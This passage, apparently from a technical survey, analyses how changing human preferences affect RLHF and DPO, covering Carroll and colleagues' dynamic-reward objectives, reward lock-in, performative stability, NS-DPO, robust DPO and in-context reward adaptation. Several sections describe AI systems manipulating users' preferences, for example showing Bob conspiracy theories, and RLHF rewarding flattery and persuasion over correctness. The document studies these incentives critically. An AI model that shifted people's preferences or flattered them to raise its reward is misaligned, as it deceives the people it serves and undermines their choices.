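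A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose annotators compare A with B only at the early date, and B with C only at the later one:

| Response | Early reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

The fitted margins are +1 for A over B and +2 for B over C, which puts A ahead of C by 3. RLHF and DPO would therefore both raise the log-odds of A over C by 3/β, even though people prefer C to A by a margin of 1 at both dates. This reversal can't happen if annotators compare all the responses equally often at each date, because each response's pooled Borda count is then an average of its counts at the two dates, and C's count is higher than A's at both. A developer could guard against the reversal by including some old answers in each new batch, so that the same annotators compare them with the new ones.

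Shirali and colleagues' impossibility result is less of an obstacle when preferences change over time than when they differ between annotators, because developers can record dates more easily than they can discover each annotator's type. With dates, they can estimate a separate margin for each period. The result still applies within each period, since today's annotators differ from one another. Dated labels can show which of two responses most people prefer today, but not always which has the higher average reward across those people.

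Shirali and colleagues' loss for recovering the average would be a poor choice when preferences change. It requires a label from every group on each pair and uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still find the optimal policy with unlimited data. If each group were a different date, the developer would discard every pair on which people's choices had changed.

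Whether to discard the old labels instead depends on the size of the drift. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels on the pair in our 70/30 example. Estimating the margin from only the 300 later labels gives a standard error of about 0.27, much smaller than the error of 3.1 from pooling. But if the margin had moved only from 1 to 0.9, pooling would be more accurate, with a typical error of about 0.10 compared with 0.13 for the later labels alone.

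## Which moment's preferences the objective serves

Even if every label is dated, a developer has to decide which date's preferences the model should serve. The latest date is the natural choice if people changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the model. It is a less obvious choice if the model caused the change, because training would then satisfy preferences that earlier training had helped create.

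*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food, and the assistant can't follow both requests.

### A decision process with changing rewards

The standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process, has situations, actions, probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has these parts:

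- s_t is the situation at time t, such as the conversation so far.
- θ_t is the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods.
- a_t is the AI's action, such as a response.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability of the next situation and cognitive state.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the reward that a person in state θ assigns to the step.

The reward r_t is the one that belongs to θ_t. Because T depends on the action, the policy can change the reward. The notation can also represent how a person in one state judges what happens in another. For example, someone can object now to being manipulated later, even if they would be happy about it when it happened.

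Carroll and colleagues call such a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward the person could come to hold. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His rewards are:

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
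|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, but in his influenced state he wants it always to show them. Adding Bob's state to the prompt, as we did earlier with the date, would put both rows into one function, but the developer would still have to choose which row scores each step.

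### Five ways to score the same interaction

Five of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare bear on RLHF. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts three steps. From the rewards above, we calculate these totals:

| Objective | Reward that scores each step | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The one Bob holds at the start | −300 | 30 |
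| Final reward | The one Bob holds at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Real-time reward | The one Bob holds at that step | 100 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | Bob's current one, for the next step only | −100 | 10 |
| Privileged reward | The one the developer selects | −300 or 300 | 30 or −300 |

The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Under this objective the system loses 100 by influencing Bob once, then gains 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues argue that this total doesn't show Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because adding the rewards assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute. If natural Bob could make his penalty larger than 100 to prevent the influence, influenced Bob could raise his reward in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

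Final reward judges an interaction by the person's preferences at the end, since people often understand an experience better once it is over. But any objections they had along the way don't count. Even in a one-step interaction, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, because the conspiracy theories are scored using Bob's preferences after they have influenced him.

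Optimizing the initial reward would honor Alice's original request. It would also give the system no direct reason to change people's preferences, because their later opinions don't affect that reward.

A myopic system can't plan to change someone now for a benefit several steps later, but it can still do harm in a single step. For example, clickbait gets clicks but reduces trust later, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also allows slower kinds of influence, such as forming a habit.

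A privileged reward works well if the developer knows which reward is right, for instance what Bob would want if he were fully informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, objects that even informed preferences can change, through drift or by choice, and that more information doesn't determine which ones to serve.

Carroll and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that any general formula can select the right reward. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, but many people would side with the energized Diana and with the natural Bob. An objective that depends only on rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

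### Which objective RLHF resembles

Carroll and colleagues match RLHF to several of these objectives, depending on when people give feedback and what counts as a time step.

If each token is treated as a step, standard RLHF resembles final reward, because an annotator reads the whole response before judging it, and by then the response may have changed what they believe or want. This comparison assumes that annotators return to the same starting state before they read the next response. On this account, training favors anything that gets a response chosen, including flattery, an authoritative tone and withholding information.

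*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a similar result from a 2024 study, in which RLHF made a model better at convincing people but not better at the task. The paper attributes this to a flawed reward model that favored human biases. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, it can also be described as influence, because coming to believe a wrong answer changes a reader's cognitive state.

If each conversational turn is a step, the same training procedure resembles myopic reward, since it trains each response for its own score and ignores later turns. Other arrangements would change the objective itself:

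| When people give feedback | What the developer maximizes | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| After every turn | Total over the conversation | Real-time reward |
| Once, at the end of the conversation | Score of the whole conversation | Final reward |
| Before training, about what they want | Total over long simulated conversations | Initial reward |

These matches require that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from the context, that people in the same state respond alike, and that the training data cover the relevant states. Otherwise, the reward model blends judgments from different people and states. Carroll and colleagues describe the blend as a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose and perhaps nobody holds. The Borda ranking from pooled labels is one such blend.

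In most RLHF the annotators are not the users, so training rewards the model for influencing annotators. A model that has learned to flatter annotators will probably flatter users too, but training doesn't reward it for changing what users will want next month. Training does create that incentive when the developer uses feedback from people the model has already influenced and counts the effect over many turns. DPO's annotators also judge responses after reading them, but DPO mainly reinforces persuasion already present in its fixed dataset.

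### How an initial reward can become locked in

Suppose Bob is already in his influenced state when the developer learns his reward. Under the initial-reward objective, always showing him conspiracy theories now scores 300 over three steps, and doing nothing scores −300. If Bob returned to his natural state by chance and wanted the system to stop, the optimal policy would influence him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

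A milder case occurs in a cooking game. A player at first enjoys only delivering plates but would come to enjoy handling onions by doing it. A robot that maximizes the player's initial reward has an incentive to keep the player away from the onions, even when handling one would raise the score.

Optimizing initial reward can also change people's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. The AI system encourages him to become a poet and remain one to satisfy that ambition, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is one.

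Periodic retraining may not fix this problem. If the developer collects new labels from Bob after he has been influenced, Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. Those labels are recent and accurately record what he wants, but training on them produces the same policy again. In this example, the developer could avoid this by switching the system off for one step before collecting labels, because Bob then returns to his natural state. A pause would not help with people whose views had changed permanently.

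Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a related cycle in a group's beliefs. N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity from their own measurements and an AI's advice, and the AI bases its advice on the users' estimates. The users don't realize that the advice already includes their earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's estimate and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. If

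(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the estimates almost surely fail to converge to the true value, even though new unbiased measurements keep arriving. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, and that fact-checking and other independent information work against lock-in.

In the simulations, 100 agents, all run on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano, repeatedly consulted an authority that summarized the agents' own views. On one topic, opinions began in two camps but were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the conceptual diversity of users' messages fell after some new versions appeared, but in some cases it rose over time. These messages are only indirect evidence about preferences, since people may write about fewer topics without wanting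 different things.

### Eight objectives and a published reply

Carroll and colleagues compare three further objectives designed to limit influence. The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the rewards the person would have held without the AI. The constrained real-time objective allows only policies under which the person's preferences change as they would without the AI. ParetoUD allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every reward the person could hold. Among these, it keeps a policy only if no other does better under one reward without doing worse under another.

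They find that all eight objectives can either produce undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Natural-shifts reward still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. The constrained objective recommends inaction in most of their examples. ParetoUD recommends inaction for both Bob and Diana, which protects Bob but leaves Diana sedentary.

The examples are small and use hand-picked rewards, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows every reward and how the AI affects it. The objectives conflict even under this favorable assumption, so better measurement of preferences alone can't resolve the conflict.

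Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept the basic model but consider ParetoUD so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in practice. They argue that inaction always meets the criterion. Inaction does always pass ParetoUD's comparison with inaction, but it can fail ParetoUD as a whole. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible version of Taylor prefers either career to remaining stuck, so ParetoUD rules out inaction.

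Kanwal and Tran propose to maximize a person's estimated well-being, subject to limits on how the AI may change them. One limit concerns conflict between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person may be with what happened, judged by their final preferences. Influenced Bob is satisfied, so this limit alone would allow the conspiracy theories. To rule them out, the proposal depends on its other limits, including one against manipulation.

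The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, proposes that an influence should have a person's approval both before and after it occurs. Natural Bob would refuse under this rule, but so would tired Diana.

### When the reward depends on the policy

The formula for the RLHF optimum remains valid for any reward that stays fixed while the policy varies, including an initial or privileged reward. With final or multi-turn real-time reward, however, a different policy can lead to a different reward. Writing r_π for the reward people hold under policy π, the formula becomes

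π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r_π(y)/β) / Z_π.

The policy now appears on both sides of the formula, so the formula is an equation to solve for the policy. A solution is a policy that is best for the preferences it produces. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that affect what they predict, calls such a solution performatively stable, because retraining would return the same model. A performatively optimal model scores best once its own effects are counted, and it need not be stable.

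For example, suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. The reward is 0 for B and 2p − 1 for A, where p is the probability the policy assigns to A. People are therefore indifferent if they see both equally often, and they come to prefer A if they see it more.

A developer who repeatedly measures the reward and retrains moves the policy from p to σ(2p − 1) each round. Starting at 0.9, the policy goes to 0.69, 0.59 and 0.55, and it settles at 0.5, the only solution of p = σ(2p − 1). The policy at 0.5 scores 0 on the KL-penalized objective.

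Now suppose the developer accounts for the policy's influence. The score is

J(p) = p(2p − 1) − KL(π‖π_ref).

Raising p now also raises the reward for A, which adds 2p to the derivative. The derivative is zero when

log(p/(1 − p)) = (2p − 1) + 2p = 4p − 1.

This gives p ≈ 0.94 and a score of about 0.36. In the earlier identity, this policy loses 0.17 by departing from the optimum for its own reward but gains 0.53 from a higher β log Z. At p = 0.5, both terms are zero.

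Ordinary retraining would move the policy away from p = 0.94. People who see this policy assign A a reward of 0.88. The best policy for that reward has p = 0.71, and further rounds of retraining bring p back to 0.5.

With a smaller β, the equation can have several solutions. At β = 0.25, they are p ≈ 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. Retraining leads to 0.98 from any starting point above 0.5 and to 0.02 from any point below it. The policy at 0.98 scores 0.79 and the one at 0.02 scores −0.17, while the reference policy scores 0. A developer who starts slightly below 0.5 would therefore end up with a policy worse than the reference, and retraining on fresh labels would keep producing that same policy.

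*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that repeated retraining with a regularized objective converges to a stable policy if, among other conditions, rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own past as well as on the policy, which is more realistic for people, whose preferences rarely change all at once. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work for stopping at stable but suboptimal policies, and seeks an algorithm that finds the optimal one.

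Convergence is less certain in RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in a policy trained with PPO, so the usual guarantee of fast convergence doesn't apply. In that analysis, retraining changes the responses used to fit the reward model, but not people's tastes. If the policy also influenced people's tastes, that would add a second source of instability.

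### Why a higher score need not mean people are better served

The scores of 0 and 0.36 in our example come from different rewards, because each policy's score uses the preferences that the policy produces. If we hold the reward fixed, the ranking reverses:

| Reward used for scoring | Policy with p = 0.5 | Policy with p = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| The one people hold at p = 0.5 (A: 0, B: 0) | 0 | −0.47 |
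| The one people hold at p = 0.94 (A: 0.88, B: 0) | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Under either reward, the policy with p = 0.5 has the higher penalized score. The influential policy scores higher only if we compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which assumes that a point of reward means the same before and after the influence. Without the KL penalty, people who have come to like A would favor the influential policy, with an expected reward of 0.83 against 0.44 for the policy with p = 0.5, but the influential policy changed their preferences.

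Comparisons can't justify that assumption, because they depend only on the margin between A and B. We attributed the whole margin of 2p − 1 to people liking A more. They might instead like A as much as before and have come to dislike B, with rewards of 0 for A and 1 − 2p for B. Annotators would make the same choices at every p, and retraining would still settle at 0.5. But the policy with p = 0.94 would score −0.52, and the best policy would have p ≈ 0.06. So we can't determine from the comparisons whether the best policy shows A 94 percent of the time or 6 percent.

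## Methods for changing preferences, tested on simulated drift

Son and colleagues propose non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which suits a developer who has decided to serve the preferences people hold now and knows the date of every label. It is a compromise between discarding the old labels and pooling everything, since it keeps every label but gives older ones less weight.

### Discounting old comparisons

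The starting point is the Bradley-Terry model with a dated reward, r_t, which statisticians had already used for sports tournaments.

The labels come from time steps 1 to T − 1, and T is the present. Son and colleagues apply the standard DPO derivation to the present reward, r_T, and obtain the DPO loss with one extra factor:

L(π_θ) = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) log σ(u).

Here u is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A label from the last step before the present has a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps, which is about two weeks if a step is a day and more than a year if a step is a month. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

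A label's date affects the loss only through this weight. A label from step t came from r_t, but the loss still uses it to estimate r_T. The discount limits the resulting error but doesn't remove it.

r_T stays fixed during training, as do the prompt distribution and the reference policy. Son and colleagues compare this target to two kinds of reward from the previous section. They liken it to a privileged reward because they give priority to present preferences, and to an initial reward because users will be using a model trained on their past preferences.

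The derivation starts with the weighted loss for an explicit reward model, so an RLHF developer could apply the same discount when fitting the reward model and leave the reinforcement learning stage unchanged.

The discount also offsets the larger gradient weight that outdated labels have once the policy has adapted to a reversal. In the earlier example, where an outdated label had weight 0.73 and a fresh one 0.27, γ = 0.95 brings the outdated label's weight below the fresh one's once the outdated label is 20 steps old.

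For an unrestricted policy, however, discounting matters only if annotators judged the same responses at different times. If all the labels on a pair come from step 10, they have the same small weight, and the discount doesn't change which policy fits them best. NS-DPO can correct the policy's preference on such a pair only if the network generalizes from newer labels on other prompts.

### What the discount does to the fitted margin

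In the 70/30 example, the first response had a margin of +1 in the early labels and −3 in the later ones, and pooling them gave a fitted margin of +0.10. Suppose the discount cuts the old labels' share of the total weight from 70 to 20 percent. The weighted share of labels that favor the first response is then 0.2 × 0.731 + 0.8 × 0.047 = 0.184, and the fitted margin is about −1.5, which has the correct sign but is only half the size of the later margin of −3.

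To see which γ has this effect, suppose the developer collected 1,000 labels on the pair at an even rate over 100 steps, and preferences changed after step 70. We calculate:

| γ | Steps until a weight halves | Old labels' share of the weight | Fitted margin | Unweighted labels with about the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | never | 70% | +0.10 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 59% | −0.20 | 920 |
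| 0.97 | 23 | 37% | −0.84 | 600 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 21% | −1.44 | 390 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 4% | −2.49 | 190 |

Even an imperfect margin can eliminate most of the loss from using the wrong policy. With β = 1, this loss falls from 0.93 for pooled labels to 0.13 at γ = 0.95. With β = 0.1, nearly all of it disappears, because any clearly negative margin makes the policy choose the second response almost every time.

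The last column shows that a smaller γ makes the estimate noisier, because fewer labels have much influence. A developer who knew that preferences had changed after step 70 would do better to use only the 300 later labels, which give the correct margin of −3 and a more precise estimate than discounting at γ = 0.9. Discounting is more useful when the date of the change is uncertain or the change is gradual.

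When preferences change gradually, the fit lags behind them. At γ = 0.95, the weighted average age of the labels is about 19 steps. In the earlier example of steady drift from +2 to −1, the fitted margin would be about −0.4 if the drift took 100 steps. This is much better than the +0.42 from pooling, but still above people's current margin of −1.

### The regret bound

Son and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is the expected reward of the optimal policy for r_T minus that of the trained policy, both measured with r_T. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

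d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

where d is the number of policy parameters, n is the number of labels, and B is an upper limit on the total drift. To calculate the drift, they take the parameters of the optimal policy at each step, measure the distance to those at the next step, and add up these distances. Since the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, the same change in people's rewards counts twice as much when β is half as large.

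The proof covers the same kind of policy as Nika and colleagues' analysis, with log-probabilities linear in a set of features. The parameters and features must be bounded, and the reference policy's responses must vary in every feature. Each time step must also supply a number of labels within fixed limits, so that more labels means a longer period. The developer must know B to set the discount at

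γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)).

Son and colleagues distinguish learning error, which comes from having a limited number of labels, from tracking error, which comes from drift. A smaller γ reduces tracking error but increases learning error. Without drift, B is zero and the formula gives γ = 1, which is ordinary DPO.

Because the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), halving it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with 4 times at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). Halving it also requires the total drift, B, to stay the same as the period gets longer. If preferences keep drifting at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets larger with more data.

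The theorem itself is also flawed, because its assumptions limit the total drift but not when it happens. Suppose preferences stay constant through step T − 1 and change by B at step T. The labels all come from before the change and contain no information about it, so adding more can't help, and the regret stays roughly constant as n grows. Yet according to the theorem, the regret approaches zero.

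We trace the error to the proof's bound on tracking error. The proof bounds a sum over steps without including the size of the drift at each step, then puts those sizes back. This is valid if the drift is spread evenly over the period, but not if it is concentrated near the end. The bound is therefore plausible for slow, steady drift but doesn't cover a sudden change shortly before deployment.

### Experiments with constructed drift

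Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known preferences. Eight parameters determined people's preferences among 16 possible responses. The parameters stayed constant for 33 steps, rotated by a quarter turn over the next 33, and then stayed constant until step 100. Each step supplied 20 labelled pairs, and the test used 100 pairs from step 101. The measure was reward accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the policy's implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher.

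NS-DPO clearly outperformed DPO, and its accuracy stayed above 80 percent for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. We calculate a total drift of about 3.1 for this experiment, so the theoretical formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, which is within that range. A sliding-window version of DPO, which drops labels older than a fixed number of steps, reached similar accuracy with its best window, 33 steps, but took longer to train. Longer windows reduced its accuracy because they included conflicting labels.

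The other experiments used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. To save computing time, Son and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the network.

One set simulated a change in public opinion using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. The labels followed opinion in the United States for the first 33 steps and opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last 33. The steps in between blended the two. To make the shift large enough, Son and colleagues kept only answers whose probability differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. They tested on questions not in the training data.

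NS-DPO scored above 60 percent for all three countries, while methods that ignore dates scored around 55 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The labels are random draws from people's opinions, so even a model that knew those opinions exactly couldn't reach 100 percent.

In another set of experiments, Son and colleagues simulated a sudden change in preferences by switching the reward model that labelled the data. They used prompts and responses from UltraFeedback and assigned each training pair at random to one of 100 steps. PairRM labelled the training pairs from before the change, and ArmoRM labelled those from after it and the test pairs. The two reward models disagreed on 50 to 100 percent of the training pairs, depending on the version of the dataset.

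NS-DPO stayed above 50 percent accuracy throughout, while DPO failed when the disagreement was large. The shares of old labels explain much of this result. We calculate them for the γ of 0.95 used in the experiment:

| First step with the new judge | Old labels' share with DPO | Old labels' share with NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

If the judges disagree on every pair and the change comes at step 81, four fifths of DPO's labels are wrong. The discount puts nearly two thirds of the weight on correct labels. Son and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally when the judges disagreed on 70 percent of the pairs or fewer.

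The third dataset came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with labels that switched from ArmoRM's helpfulness score to its safety score. In the two experiments with sudden changes, NS-DPO's advantage was as much as 20 percentage points and was largest when the change came late. When the labels shifted gradually from helpfulness to safety, the advantage was more than 10 points.

In the sudden version of this third experiment, though, Son and colleagues set γ using the date of the change:

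γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − t_c),

where t_c is the step at which the change occurs. For a change at step 81 this gives 0.76, and labels from before the change have less than a hundredth of the weight of the newest ones. A developer who knew t_c could simply have discarded the older labels. The UltraFeedback results are better evidence for the method, because γ was the same for all three dates.

### A control without drift, and dates in the prompt

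Son and colleagues also tested whether discounting does harm when preferences haven't drifted, by training on UltraFeedback labels that all came from the same judge. NS-DPO matched DPO, and they conclude that NS-DPO is safe to use even if a developer doesn't know whether preferences have drifted.

This conclusion may not hold for smaller datasets. With γ = 0.95 and labels spread evenly over 100 steps, 10,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 3,900 unweighted ones. That may still be plenty for choosing the better of two responses. A developer with only a few hundred labels on a topic would be more likely to notice the loss.

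Adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO did not help meaningfully in the country experiment. The task should have been easy, since preferences had been constant for the last 33 steps and the model only needed to treat step 101 like step 100. Apparently it didn't learn to connect the number in the prompt with the change in opinions. A larger model, or a calendar date instead of a step number, might work better, so this one failure doesn't rule out the approach.

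### How far the results carry over

Son and colleagues simulated the drift in all these experiments by choosing countries, judges and qualities that disagree, then selecting or constructing data with enough disagreement. This is a reasonable way to test whether the algorithm works, but it doesn't show how often real preference data contain drift this large. If people's answers change on 5 percent of pairs instead of 50, the control experiment better indicates what a developer would gain.

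In most of the experiments, the preferences had also stopped changing well before the test. In both the artificial data and the country data, they stay fixed for about the last third of the steps. The experiments therefore test whether a method can forget old preferences more than whether it can keep up with new ones. The test comes only one step after the last label, whereas users may use a model for months.

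Reward accuracy measures whether the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. It does not evaluate the text the model generates, so a model can score well and still produce the rejected response more often than the preferred one.

Son and colleagues trained the reference policy on the preferred responses in the dataset, apparently without discounting the old ones, so that policy may still reflect outdated preferences. Reward accuracy would not reveal this, because the implicit reward is based on the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference policy's. Having current annotators compare the models' own answers would reveal it.

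### Training for the worst case

A developer without dates can't discount old labels. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead train a policy to do as well as possible if the data turn out to be somewhat wrong. Their objective is

min over θ of max over P of E_P[DPO loss], where D(P, P_data) ≤ ρ.

P is a possible distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels, and D measures its distance from the training distribution. The inner maximization finds the distribution within radius ρ that is worst for the policy, and training improves the policy on that distribution. Because P includes the prompts, the method can guard against prompt shift as well as preference drift.

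Xu and colleagues use two measures of distance. The KL version, KLDPO, gives more weight to comparisons that the policy fits badly. The practical algorithm weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a temperature that the developer sets. A smaller τ puts more weight on the worst-fitting comparisons.

The Wasserstein version, WDPO, also considers comparisons that are close to those in the data but not in it. It adds a penalty for a loss that changes sharply when a comparison changes slightly. This makes sense only if a small distance between two texts corresponds to a small difference for people. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, notes that this may not hold.

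For KLDPO, we can calculate the effect on an unrestricted policy when a prompt has two responses and unlimited labels. If each gradient step treats the weights as fixed, training stops when

u = m̂ · τ/(1 + τ),

where m̂ is the pooled margin and u is the margin in implicit reward. This is the same policy that DPO would reach with β multiplied by (1 + τ)/τ. With τ = 1, for instance, KLDPO is equivalent to doubling β.

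In the 70/30 example, KLDPO with τ = 1 reduces the fitted margin from 0.10 to 0.05. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the first response 63 percent of the time, down from 74 percent. Its score under the current rewards rises from 0.77 to about 1.1, but the reference policy would score 1.5. A smaller τ moves the policy closer to the reference, but the policy never favors the second response, because robust training reduces the damage from outdated labels without providing information about current preferences.

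Unlike in this idealized case, most pairs in real datasets have a single label, so KLDPO puts the most weight on labels that conflict with what the network has learned from similar pairs. These may be the newest labels in an old dataset, outdated labels in a mostly new one, or mistakes.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policy parameters of both versions converge to their robust target at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better rate is possible. Even with unlimited data, both versions would converge to a compromise across all the distributions within the radius, which is generally not the best policy for any one group of users.

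### Results for robust DPO

Xu and colleagues ran the clearest test of a preference shift, using GPT-2 and a reward that mixed anger and fear. They generated the training labels from a mixture with a weight of 0.1 on anger, then evaluated the policies on mixtures ranging from pure fear to pure anger. DPO did best close to the training mixture, and its reward fell considerably as the evaluation moved towards anger. WDPO and KLDPO were much more stable and did better than DPO after a shift.

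In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of ArmoRM's scores, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated the models on five scores. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. Some of those scores were also part of the training reward, so the robust methods may have helped for reasons other than the shift, for example by reducing overfitting.

They also tested models on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks after training them to prefer responses with high ArmoRM scores:

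| Benchmark, with Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | KLDPO (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning) | 0.44 | 0.36 |

On the three other benchmarks, KLDPO scored slightly higher than DPO. These results are harder to interpret as evidence of robustness to changing preferences, because the benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training. By our formula, setting τ = 0.01 is equivalent to multiplying β by 101 in the idealized case, so KLDPO may have done better simply by changing the original model less.

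The survey warns that robust DPO is conservative, which can lower average utility, and that it doesn't protect against every shift outside the chosen set. A large radius, like a large β, reduces the benefit of training if preferences stay the same.

### Inferring the reward from recent examples

NS-DPO and robust DPO both produce a fixed policy. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) instead train an adaptable reward model, a transformer, on comparisons from many people with different preferences. Given a few comparisons from a new person in its input, the model predicts which response in another pair that person would prefer. Its parameters don't change, so a developer could replace old comparisons with recent ones whenever preferences shift, without retraining the model.

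Their theoretical analysis uses a simplified one-layer transformer. For each example, the model takes the difference between the two responses' features, with the sign set by which response was chosen. It then averages these differences and applies a linear transformation. They prove that the model's predictions can remain wrong even with unlimited examples.

A case with one feature shows why. If a person's margin is m and we code their choices as +1 and −1, their average choice is tanh(m/2), which is 0.46 for a margin of 1 and 0.96 for a margin of 4. A linear rule that correctly converts 0.46 into 1 would convert 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4. The model would then underestimate how reliably a person with a margin of 4 chooses the preferred response. With several features, these errors can also change which response the model predicts.

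Sun and colleagues say that even expressive transformers cannot adapt from binary labels alone, but their proof covers only this linear transformer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of the choices give the margins exactly when comparisons are unlimited. A model that could learn this nonlinear conversion from choices to margins would not have the bias.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. They assume that a person gathers noisy evidence for one response or the other until it reaches a threshold, and that the evidence builds up faster when the margin is larger. In suitable units, this model gives

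m = ½ · (average choice)/(average response time).

Strong preferences produce fast, consistent choices, and the ratio recovers the margin linearly. With response times, the linear transformer's error approaches zero as the numbers of examples and annotators grow, even for preferences unlike those in training. But a developer needs several annotators who share a reward to calculate the averages.

In a simulation, Sun and colleagues trained on people from two groups and tested on a third group with different preferences. They used both the simplified transformer and a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters:

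| Model and input | Familiar preferences | New preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified transformer, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Simplified transformer, with response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times helped a great deal with new preferences but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar ones. The simulated times followed exactly the process the method assumes, so the test conditions favored the method.

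The test on real people used an existing experiment in which 42 participants chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one item from the chosen pair at random. Sun and colleagues treated some participants as the new group. Given 16 example choices, accuracy on this group was 70.5 percent with response times and 63.1 percent without. Given four, the figures were 60.5 and 58.1 percent, so a handful of recent choices gives little benefit.

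Neither test involved language model responses or people whose preferences changed over time. Both simulated the change by switching to different people. The results may also not carry over from foods to text, since the time someone takes to compare two long answers depends on how fast they read. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure in practice and suggest looking for other signals of preference strength.

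A refitted reward model benefits users only once the developer retrains the policy with it or uses it to choose among several answers.

### What each method must know about the change

| Method | Information about the change | After another change |
|---|---|---|
| NS-DPO | The date of each label, and enough about the speed or date of the change to set γ | New labels and retraining |
| Robust DPO | The size of the shift to guard against, but no dates | No retraining, if the shift is within the chosen range |
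| In-context reward adaptation | Recent comparisons from the people to be served, with response times in the proposed version | New examples for the reward model, then retraining or answer selection |

Of the three methods, only robust DPO can protect against a change that happens after the last label, which it does by staying closer to the reference policy. The developer has to choose ρ or τ without knowing how large the change will be. NS-DPO and in-context adaptation can move towards the new preferences, but only after some people have expressed them in labels.

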